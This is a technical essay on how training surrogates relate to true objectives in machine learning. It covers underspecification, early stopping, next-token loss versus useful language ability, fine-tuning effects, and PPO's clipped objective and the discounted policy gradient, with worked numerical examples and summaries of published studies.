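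A held-out set from the training source can be used to estimate the population risk, but it may not determine the shift term. For example, a classifier might have the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ describes an animal's shape and $x_2$ the background. In every photograph from the source, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand, so both features equal the label $y$. The gradients for the two weights are then identical, so training leaves the difference $w_1 - w_2$ at its random starting value.

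One run might end with weights $(3, 1)$ and another with $(1, 3)$. Both models give a score of $4y$, or 98.2% confidence in the right label, on every training and held-out photograph. In new photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass, $x_2 = -y$, so the first model scores $2y$ and is always right, while the second scores $-2y$ and is always wrong. More photographs from the original source cannot distinguish the two models, because their losses are equal on every one.

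Models that differ only in details such as the random seed can have nearly the same held-out score but behave differently when tested under changed conditions. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification and found it in image, medical and language models.

The work of Kim and colleagues contains indirect evidence that today's pretraining leaves a similar freedom. They trained models of 300 million parameters that differed only in random seed and averaged their logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities). If $p_k(y)$ is model $k$'s probability for token $y$, the average of $K$ models has a log loss equal to their mean loss plus $\ln Z$, where

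$$Z = \sum_y \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y)^{1/K} \le 1$$

$Z$ equals 1 only when all the models give the same probabilities, so any improvement over the mean loss measures their disagreement. The fitted curves give a loss of about 3.60 for one such model and 3.34 for a very large ensemble, roughly a quarter of a nat lower. This shows that different seeds produce different models with similar losses. Because the text came from the training source, the result doesn't show how those models would differ on unfamiliar text.

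### Stopping rules as evidence of what engineers want

Many engineers stop training when the loss or error rate on held-out examples starts to rise, even though the training loss is still falling. If they wanted only the lowest average training loss, they would continue until the gradient reached zero. In the clinic example, someone checking the model on a large second group of patients would stop near 0.6, even though the average training loss is lower at 0.7. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls fitting the training data an intermediate goal.

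Kim and colleagues write this arrangement as a formula. With $\mathcal{A}(D,H)$ for the model that results from data $D$ and settings $H$, such as the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight decay, they seek

$$\min_H \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{A}(D,H))$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the held-out loss. Gradient descent happens inside $\mathcal{A}$, and the researchers' search happens outside it. For their largest models, this search chose a weight decay more than thirty times the usual value, which makes the training loss harder to reduce. Lovelace and colleagues likewise found that a tenfold increase cut their repetition penalty by about 70%.

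Bottou and Bousquet show that, for convex problems with limited computing time, stochastic gradient descent is among the best methods for reducing the population risk, even though it is among the worst for minimizing the empirical risk accurately. It processes more examples in the time available, which reduces the population risk more than minimizing the loss precisely on fewer examples.

This evidence identifies the aim only as closely as the held-out measure does. In the 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tracked, log loss and error rate would have led to different stopping points. The best settings also depend on how the model will be used. Kim and colleagues found that models meant for a large ensemble do better with more epochs and less weight decay than a model meant to be used alone, and this change lowered the ensemble's predicted limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Held-out results also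 vary by chance because the sample is finite. If 100 models each have a true error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, the best of them on 1,000 held-out examples will typically appear to have an error rate of about 7.6%.

### The case for the sample

One can accept all of this and still hold that training optimizes something about the sample. If the examples, their order and the random seed are fixed, the final weights are the same whatever population the examples came from. Changing one example changes the weights but not the population. On this view, the gradient is unbiased only as an average over the samples the engineer might have drawn, and the program computes gradients only for the ones she did draw. Early stopping shows what she is aiming for, but the held-out loss never enters the gradient.

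Naming the population as the objective raises a further difficulty, because a sample does not determine its population. The cow photographs could have been drawn from "pictures of cows" or from "pictures of cows on grass". The one-pass result applies to the distribution the collection process samples from, which may be narrower than the one the designer had in mind.

These points correctly describe what the update rule responds to, but they do not show that training minimizes the average loss over the sample. A one-pass program uses only the sample, but it never returns to an example to lower its loss, and in the construction of Vansover-Hager and colleagues it leaves the average loss well above its minimum. With repeated passes, the claim is much closer to true, at least until the engineer adds weight decay or stops the run early.

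## Next-token loss as a stand-in for useful language ability

Hardly anyone wants next-token predictions for their own sake, so it is less clear what a language model's next-token loss stands in for than it is with an image classifier, whose surrogate and target concern the same labels.

### From single tokens to whole texts

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is a product:

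$$P(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A language model $q$ gives a probability to each next token, and the product of these probabilities over a text $y$ is the text's probability, $q(y)$. The next-token losses therefore add up to $-\ln q(y)$. For example, if a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the text has a probability of 0.09. The three losses are 0.693, 1.609 and 0.105 nats, which add up to 2.408, or $-\ln 0.09$.

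Averaging over the texts that a distribution $P$ produces gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[-\ln q(y)\right] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(P)$ is the average of $-\ln P(y)$. It measures how unpredictable the text is, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's, and is zero only when the two are equal. So lowering the next-token loss brings the model's distribution closer to the text's, and the loss cannot fall below the text's entropy.

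Suppose 80% of the texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney". The lowest possible loss on that token is 0.500 nats, and a model reaches it by giving the two names probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.929 nats, although it would give the right answer more often.

Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so developers cannot tell how much of a model's loss is still avoidable. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted a formula to many training runs and extrapolated it to a model of unlimited size with unlimited text. The estimated loss was 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.6. That interval is much wider than the differences in loss that developers use to choose between models.

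### What a perfect imitation still lacks

A model with the lowest possible loss would write "Sydney" one time in five. To get useful answers from it, a developer has to add something that is not in the loss.

A developer can get correct answers more often by writing a better prompt. If encyclopedia articles name "Canberra" as Australia's capital 99% of the time, a prompt that looks like the start of such an article will produce the right answer 99% of the time. The developer can also always take the most probable token, which gives "Canberra" here but would give "Sydney" if most writers had made that mistake. With *Best-of-N*, the developer samples $N$ responses and keeps the one that scores highest on some test of quality. If each of 16 independent samples has a 10% chance of being correct and the test recognizes correct answers, this method returns a correct answer about 81% of the time.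 The developer can also change the distribution itself by training the model further, on examples of good answers or with rewards.

### Can next-token loss be consistent for usefulness?

The consistency theorems concern whether minimizing a surrogate also minimizes a target that depends on the same distribution. The share of next tokens guessed correctly is one such target for a language model, and cross-entropy is a calibrated surrogate for it, as for any classification task. But usefulness is not a function of the text distribution. Two companies might train on exactly the same text, one to build a reference tool for surgeons and the other a tutor for small children. The perfect minimizer would be the same for both, but the best response to a question about the heart would differ. No rule that uses only the model's probabilities can return the best response in both cases, so the question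 of whether cross-entropy is consistent for usefulness has no answer.

The rule that turns probabilities into responses can also depend on the target, as it did for the clinic that weighed missed cases nine to one and lowered its threshold to 0.1. For a language model, such a rule could be Best-of-N with a reward $r(x,y)$ that is 1 if $y$ is a good response to the prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise. The question is then whether a low next-token loss guarantees that Best-of-N will find good responses.

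Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, answer a version of this question. They assume that good responses have at least some minimum probability in the training text, since a model that reproduces the text perfectly would otherwise never produce them. They then define the coverage profile of a model $q$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim P}\left[\frac{P(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

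A low value is good despite the name, because it is the share of the text's responses that the model makes at least $N$ times rarer than they are in the text. If a correct proof has a probability of 0.1 in the text and 0.001 in the model, the ratio is 100, so the proof counts as missed at $N = 50$ but not at $N = 200$. The developer would need about a hundred times as many samples to find it as they would if the model matched the text. The researchers prove that, up to constant factors, coverage of good responses determines how well Best-of-N does. If 10% of the text's responses are correct and the model misses 1% of all responses, it could be missing up to a tenth of the correct ones.

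### Why low loss guarantees so little, and why coverage can still be good

The loss does limit the coverage profile. Chen and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q)}{\ln N - 1}$$

for $N \ge e$. The divergence here is for whole responses, so it usually grows with their length. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token sounds small, but over 1,000 tokens it comes to 10 nats. To guarantee that the model misses at most 10% of responses, $\ln N$ would then have to be 101, which means about $7 \times 10^{43}$ samples.

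Actual coverage can be much better than this bound. Suppose one text in a thousand has a certain rare ending and a developer has 500 texts. There is a 61% chance that none of them has the rare ending. In that case, a model fitted by maximum likelihood gives the ending zero probability. The model's expected log loss is infinite, but it misses only 0.1% of the responses.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar but much more general result. If a model gives a training response $1/N$ of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that response is $\ln N$ lower than under the true distribution, or 6.9 nats lower for $N = 1{,}000$. A model that did this on many responses could not have the highest likelihood. For the simple linear language models they analyse, the resulting bound on coverage barely depends on response length, while the KL divergence can grow in proportion to it.

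This result is the closest thing to a consistency theorem for next-token loss, but its conditions are demanding. The model class must contain the true distribution, and training must find the exact maximum of the likelihood. For stochastic gradient descent with one pass over the data, the dependence on length returns in the worst case, though rescaling the gradients can remove it. In the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the KL divergence kept falling. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one for Best-of-N, so the loss was an imperfect way to choose a model even under controlled conditions.

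### Twenty decisive tokens in a thousand

Developers usually report loss as an average over tokens, which can hide large changes in ability. Take a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem in which 20 tokens are decisive, such as the digits of intermediate results, and an error in any of them ruins the answer. If the model gives each decisive token a probability of 0.95 when the earlier ones are correct, it gets all 20 right with a probability of $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. At 0.99 the chance is 82%. The mean loss falls by

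$$\frac{20\,(\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.95)}{1000} \approx 0.0008 \text{ nats}$$

A change in loss on the other 980 tokens can affect the mean more. If a model became slightly better at predicting which synonyms writers use, and its loss on each of these tokens fell by 0.001 nats, the mean loss would fall by 0.00098 nats, but its answers would not improve.

The improvement is still clear in the losses on the 20 decisive tokens. Their sum falls by 0.825 nats, which exactly matches the rise in the chance of success by a factor of $e^{0.825} = 2.28$. The average loss improves so little because it includes all the other tokens. The example is harsher than real solutions, where a model may notice an early slip and correct it. Real solutions also don't come with their decisive tokens labeled in advance. But the basic pattern seems realistic. Chen and colleagues note that most tokens are nearly determined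 by the preceding ones, and for one class of models their bound depends on the amount of variation at a few "pivotal" tokens instead of on the full length.

Although averaging can hide a lot, next-token loss can still predict ability when the losses on decisive and ordinary tokens fall together. Whether they do depends on how the models being compared differ.

### Models trained on the same text

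The best evidence that next-token loss tracks useful language ability comes from experiments with a fixed corpus. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text with the same tokenizer and architecture. They tested the models on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. For the three models they followed through training, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA (factual questions) and weakest on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), at −0.804.

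Correlations like these are easy to obtain when both quantities improve steadily during training. The stronger evidence is that models with the same loss had about the same scores, even when they differed in size or in the amount of text they were trained on.

On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU and the mathematics problems of GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. This might be partly because some answers depend on many decisive tokens. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 at each of 20 decisive points would solve about one problem in a million, so real progress would not show up in the score. But this cannot explain MMLU, where the answer is a single choice. Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct choice on MMLU, which changes smoothly, and it began to rise at the same threshold. So even in their experiments,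 extending the curve from models with higher losses would not have predicted the later scores.

Qin and colleagues provide newer evidence from models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They trained some on fresh text only, some on repeated text and some on a mixture of original and paraphrased documents. They measured loss in bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes and so does not depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against this loss, all the runs fell on a single curve. Repetition and paraphrasing affected accuracy only as much as their effect on the loss would predict.

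For harder benchmarks such as GSM8K, where models this small give almost no correct answers, Qin and colleagues measured the bits per byte of the reference answer. Those runs also fell on one curve, but this shows only that loss on general text predicts loss on particular answers, and is little evidence of how often a model would solve the problems. They call validation loss a "sufficient statistic" for ability regardless of training settings, which is too strong a claim to base on tests of base models trained on one corpus and scored mostly by averages over several tasks.

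### Different text and different tests

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, show that the relationship between loss and downstream performance can depend heavily on the text used to measure the loss. They reanalysed an earlier study of models trained on different corpora, including C4 (web pages) and RedPajama (a broader mixture). With loss measured on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation. With loss measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at HellaSwag for a given loss. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, changing the validation text reversed which training corpus looked better.

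Both analyses used the same model answers and differed only in the average on the horizontal axis. A model can have a high loss on code because it was trained on little of it, yet be no worse at choosing a plausible continuation.

Lourie and colleagues also examined all 46 benchmarks in the earlier study and found that scores followed a smooth, predictable trend on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly. Lower loss can still go with better scores on a benchmark counted as irregular. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, for example, MMLU scores were flat at first and rose only once the loss was low enough, a pattern that would count as irregular. A narrow range of losses can also hide a trend, as happened with the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ in a second set of models. The result is therefore a better reason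 to check each benchmark before relying on the loss than to think that loss and ability are unrelated.

If weighting all tokens equally causes part of the problem, a weighted average should predict scores better. Ge, Xing and colleagues tested this in *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) on more than 50 open models from different developers. They took 550 short texts, mostly from the benchmarks, and trained a small scoring layer to weight each token so that the weighted loss of smaller models predicted their benchmark scores. They then used the same weights to predict the scores of larger models. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) prediction error in percentage points, calculated from their results.

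| Benchmark | Average loss on all tokens | Loss on correct answers only | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 15.5 | 18.2 | 3.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 24.1 | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 27.3 | 31.4 | 7.9 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 5.6 | 18.2 | 6.7 |

The weighted loss did far better than the plain average on three of the four benchmarks, and also on two Chinese exams. The plain average did slightly better on HellaSwag, which seems reasonable because choosing a plausible continuation is close to what next-token loss measures. In one example, the high-weight tokens were those that required the model to track who held which ball after a series of swaps, which fits the idea of decisive tokens.

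The comparison somewhat favours the weighted loss, because it had many more adjustable numbers and Ge and colleagues fitted them to benchmark scores. The comparison also mixed base models with chat models, and later training can raise a model's loss on ordinary text without making it worse at exams. Still, the researchers made the predictions for larger models than those they used to fit the weights. Loss on the correct answers also gave poor results, so measuring loss only on the final answer does not solve the problem. The researchers suspect that differences in pretraining data distort that loss.

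### After fine-tuning

All the results on fixed corpora concern base models, but most users receive a fine-tuned model. A base model's next-token loss depends only on the probabilities it assigns before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the same fine-tuning can affect two models differently even if their probabilities were similar beforehand.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in an extreme case in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models to predict hidden tokens, rather than the next token, in artificial text from sources whose exact probabilities they could compute, so they knew the lowest possible loss. Once the loss had almost reached this minimum, they either fine-tuned the models for classification tasks or trained a linear classifier on the models' internal activations. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones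 with almost the same loss, and accuracy kept rising with further pretraining after the loss had stopped falling.

At the exact minimum, all these models would give the same probabilities for every text the source can produce, so no prompt of that kind could distinguish them, even with Best-of-N sampling. The difference appears only when someone trains on top of the model or uses its internal activations. Liu and colleagues' results can therefore be compatible with a close relationship between loss and base models' scores.

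Ordinary language models show a similar effect, although they are not at the minimum. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained five groups of models, varying only the weight decay within each group, then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. In the group with one billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, 2.6088, compared with 2.6208 for 0.3 and 2.7064 for 1.0. After fine-tuning, however, the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 were both noticeably more accurate than the one trained with 0.1. In four of the five groups, the weight decay that was best after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest validation loss. In the fifth, which had the largest models, at four billion parameters, the two were the same.

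Han and colleagues still found that models with lower loss tended to perform better after fine-tuning, although no group had more than ten models. They suggest that stronger weight decay makes it easier for a simple classifier to identify properties such as a text's topic from a model's internal representations. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not show that the change in representations causes the improvement.

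Longer pretraining can also lower the loss yet make the fine-tuned model worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after training to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on a test of instruction following, and 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint.

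These checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters separately for each token budget, reducing the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss, and beyond some point this extra increase exceeded the benefit of further training. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

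Liu and colleagues had also found that models whose loss rose less when their weights changed did better on later tasks. But longer training made models less sensitive to such changes in their experiments and more sensitive in those of Springer and colleagues. Sensitivity may therefore matter in both cases, but the number of training steps does not determine it. However, Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found that a measure of this kind failed to predict results for models trained on strings that describe molecules. Training one such model for longer lowered its loss, but on 26 of 36 tasks lower loss went with worse results for a linear classifier on its frozen activations. When they increased the size of the model instead, lower loss usually went with better results.

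It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest commercial models. Springer and colleagues did not observe the decline in OLMo-7B trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is far fewer tokens per parameter than the smaller model had. Han and colleagues think that for very large models, a much lower pretraining loss may matter more than being easier to fine-tune. The experiments do show that the best weight decay depends on whether one measures before or after fine-tuning. For the billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a developer comparing validation losses would keep the weight decay at 0.1, while one comparing accuracy after fine-tuning would choose 0.3.

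## How PPO's clipped objective relates to expected return

Unlike log loss, PPO's surrogate changes during training, each time the program collects new data. It also corresponds to its target, expected return, differently from how log loss corresponds to the error rate.

PPO is a policy gradient method. Such methods train a policy that takes actions in a series of states. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Expected return has a usable slope even if the reward is just a right-or-wrong mark, because the policy picks its actions at random and a small change in its probabilities slightly changes the average reward. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ and expected return $J(\theta)$, the slope is

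$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterward, minus the expected return from following the policy from $s$. Following the gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more probable.

The average in this formula is over data from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so the old data no longer give the correct gradient. Collecting new data for every update is slow, and engineers use a surrogate so they can make several updates with each batch.

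### A surrogate with the right slope at one point

Consider a game with at most two moves. Choosing "continue" on the first move earns 1 point and leads to the second move, where choosing it again loses 2 points. Choosing "stop" on either move ends the game with no further reward. The policy receives the same observation on both moves, so it continues with the same probability $p$ on each. Its expected return is $p - 2p^2$, which is highest at $p = 0.25$.

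Suppose the old policy, $\mu$, has $p = 0.1$ and an expected return of 0.08. Continuing on the first move gives $1 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.8$ on average, so its advantage is $+0.72$, while stopping has an advantage of $-0.08$. On the second move, continuing has an advantage of $-1.8$ and stopping has an advantage of $+0.2$.

The old policy's advantages are enough to compute the return of any new policy $\pi$ exactly:

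$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credits this identity to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. It holds because each advantage is, on average, the reward plus the change in expected future return under $\mu$. Over an episode, these changes cancel except for the expected return at the start.

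In the game, the new policy always reaches the first move, where its average advantage is $0.8p - 0.08$. It reaches the second move with probability $p$, and its average advantage there is $0.2 - 2p$. The change in return is therefore $0.8p - 0.08 + p(0.2 - 2p)$.

A program with data only from the old policy doesn't know how often the new one will reach each state. The surrogate uses the old policy's frequencies instead:

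$$L_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_t r_t\,A^\mu(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The probability ratio $r_t$ corrects for the change in the policy's action probabilities in each state, but not for the change in how often it reaches each state. In the game, the surrogate keeps the probability of reaching the second move at 0.1, so it equals $0.8p - 0.08 + 0.1(0.2 - 2p) = 0.6p - 0.06$.

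| New $p$ | Surrogate | True change in return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.0120 | 0.0112 |
| 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| 1.00 | 0.54 | −1.08 |

At $p = 0.1$ both functions are zero and have a slope of 0.6. They differ by $2(p-0.1)^2$, so the surrogate is accurate only for small changes in $p$. The surrogate is highest at $p = 1$, where the policy always continues and loses a point in every game.

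This failure depends on the policy having to act the same way on both moves. If the policy could choose separately in every state and the advantages were exact, maximizing the surrogate would select the best action in each state, which could not lower the return. But a neural network uses the same weights in all states. Engineers also estimate advantages from samples, so a good action that happened to precede a bad result can receive a negative estimate.

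### TRPO's limit and PPO's clipping

The surrogate's error can be bounded by how far the policy moves. Total variation is the amount of probability that differs between two distributions. In the game it is $|p - 0.1|$. For episodes of at most $T$ actions, with total rewards no larger than $\xi$ in size, Qi and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L_\mu(\pi) - 2\xi T(T-1)D^2$$

where $D$ is the largest total variation in any state. In the game, moving to $p = 0.12$ guarantees an improvement of at least $0.012 - 0.0016 = 0.0104$. For a response of 1,000 tokens with rewards between 0 and 1, however, the penalty is already about 2 when $D$ is 0.001, and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

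TRPO (trust region policy optimization), the predecessor of PPO, maximizes the surrogate subject to a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. In theory the limit applies in every state, but in practice the program approximates the average divergence over the states in the batch. Each step is expensive to compute. PPO replaces the limit with a change to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_t \min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

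The clip function replaces ratios outside the range with its nearest end. The table shows the possible cases for $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the ratio |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the ratio |
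| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

PPO stops rewarding further increases in a good action's probability once that action has become 20% more probable, but it still corrects a bad action that has become more probable.

In the game, clipping moves the surrogate's maximum from $p = 1$ to $p = 0.12$. Above that value, the gain from continuing on the first move stops increasing, but the loss from continuing on the second keeps growing. The program then collects a new batch with $p = 0.12$ and builds a new surrogate. If it maximizes the clipped objective exactly each time, five batches bring $p$ to 0.249, almost the best value. A sixth overshoots to 0.30, which lowers the return from 0.125 to 0.120.

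### An objective for one batch

PPO's unclipped surrogate has the same slope as expected return at the old policy, but its maximum can be a terrible policy, so PPO works only if training stays far enough away from that maximum. Log loss relates to the error rate in almost the opposite way. It has a slope where the error rate has none, but its minimum gives the best decisions, and consistency theorems assume that training gets close to that minimum.

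The surrogate's value also does not measure progress over a run. A policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero, so the unclipped surrogate starts at zero in every batch, however good the policy is. Engineers have to look at the rewards to know whether training is working.

It is hard to regard the surrogate as the objective of the whole run, because PPO maximizes each surrogate for only a few updates and then discards it. The surrogates' common purpose is to increase expected return. But this argument assumes that each update increases expected return, which does not follow from the formula alone.

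### Experiments on simulated robots

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared the surrogate with the true reward on simulated robots learning to walk or hop. They moved a policy's weights along the direction of its next update and measured both. Early in training, the two rose together. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. Using far more data to compute the update largely removed this mismatch for TRPO, but it persisted for PPO, so sampling noise cannot be the whole explanation in PPO's case.

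Gradient estimates from the usual batch of about 2,000 state–action pairs were also poor. They correlated only weakly with estimates from millions of pairs, and sometimes not at all or negatively. The advantage estimates relied partly on a value network, which learns to predict future return. This network fitted its training targets well, but its predictions were off from the true values by about 50%. Even so, agents trained without it earned almost ten times less reward.

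The results show that a single update is weak evidence of progress, but not that PPO fails to raise expected return, since the policies still improved. *Cliff Diving* (2022) notes that the plots did not use filter-normalized directions, which are random directions scaled to match the network's weights. This affects comparisons with random directions more than the finding about the update direction.

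In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then asked how much of PPO's success came from its objective. They found nine "code-level optimizations" in a standard PPO implementation, including rescaled rewards, clipped rewards and a declining learning rate. They trained PPO and TRPO with and without such optimizations, and also trained a version of PPO that kept them but did not clip the ratio. Each entry in the table is the average reward of at least 80 agents.

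| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with code-level additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions but no ratio clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO without additions | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |

On Hopper, the additions improved PPO by 17% and TRPO by 21%, while the two algorithms did about equally well when both had the additions or both lacked them. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that such additions often matter much more than the choice of algorithm. That holds for Hopper but is too strong for Humanoid, where the additions improved PPO by 132 points and switching to TRPO with the additions gained another 224. The version without ratio clipping also had an advantage, because the researchers searched for its best combination of additions, while PPO used a standard one.

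The experiments also showed that clipping does not keep the ratios within its limits. During training on Humanoid, the largest ratios regularly exceeded 1.2. All ratios equal one at the start of each batch, so the first update is the same as it would be without clipping, and its size depends on the learning rate. Once the ratio for an action with a positive advantage exceeds the upper limit, that action's gradient is zero, so its own term does not bring the ratio back down. Updates for other actions can push the ratio further up because they change the same weights. The average KL divergence nevertheless stayed small in well-tuned runs.

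If clipping does not enforce its limits, it may still help by removing outliers, as *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) suggests. As the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, a few very large ratios can dominate the average gradient. Garg and colleagues replaced ratio clipping and two related forms of clipping with a different way of averaging gradients. They divided each batch into blocks, averaged the gradients within each block and took a geometric median of the averages, so a few extreme blocks had little influence. This version came close to ordinary PPO on seven of eight robot tasks.

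The result shows that another method can replace clipping, although it doesn't prove that outliers were the only problem. A further experiment supports the outlier explanation. When the researchers made 20 or 30 passes over each batch instead of 10, without clipping or the median, performance fell even though the KL divergence stayed limited.

Some of the additions also change the optimization target. For example, a program that clips every reward to between −10 and 10 estimates the return from the clipped rewards, which can differ from the return researchers use to judge the policy.

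### An update that may not be a gradient

Many reinforcement learning programs for control tasks discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below one. The correct gradient of the discounted return uses this factor both to discount the rewards that follow each action and to give less weight to actions taken later in the episode. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed eight popular algorithms, including PPO and TRPO, and found that all eight omit the reduced weight on later actions. Only one of the original papers acknowledged the omission. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) also observes that people have often mistaken the resulting update for the gradient of the discounted return.

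Nota and Thomas prove that this update need not be the gradient of any function. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 only by making the right choice twice, with probabilities $a$ and $b$. The update then has a slope of $\gamma b$ for $a$ and of $a$ for $b$. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and raise both probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. If these were the slopes of some function, raising $a$ first would increase the function by

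$$0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.588$$

Raising $b$ first would increase it by $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.552$. The two routes would give a function different values at the same point, so no function has these slopes. With $\gamma = 1$, both routes give 0.6, the true change in return.

The update can even lead to the worst possible policy. In another example, the policy makes two decisions that matter and must use the same action probabilities for both. The better action earns 1 instead of −1 the first time. The second time, it earns −2 instead of +2 but leads to a later reward of 100 instead of −100. With $\gamma = 0$, the update counts only immediate rewards but weights both decisions equally, so the better action's loss of 4 in the second decision outweighs its gain of 2 in the first. The policy therefore approaches a total return of −99, when the best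 possible is +99. Its discounted return, which counts only the first reward, also approaches its lowest value, −1. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for $\gamma = 0.99$ when episodes are long.

These examples are artificial, and the algorithms work well on many tasks for reasons that remain unclear. In a revision of October 2026, Nota and Thomas explain that the theorem does not apply to PPO's surrogate for a fixed batch, because that surrogate is an ordinary function with a gradient. So with discounting, PPO can have a definite objective within each batch even if no single function is the objective across all batches. The problem doesn't arise in the usual setting for language models, where $\gamma = 1$.

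### One reward for a whole response

In language model training, a complete response often receives one reward, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, but the updates adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. To correct exactly for using old responses, an estimate of the new policy's expected reward must weight each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which is the product of its token ratios. If every token in a 1,000-token response had a ratio of 1.01, the response would have a weight of about 21,000, so a few responses could dominate the estimate.

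Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that the usual token-level objective replaces this product with a sum. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ with a small $\delta_t$, then

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

For 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.0001, the approximation gives 1.100 and the exact product is 1.105. With ratios of 1.01, it gives 11 instead of 21,000. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also states that the surrogate and expected reward have equal gradients at the policy that generated the responses. A token-level objective is therefore compatible with a reward for the whole response, but only while the policy being trained is close to the one that generated the responses.

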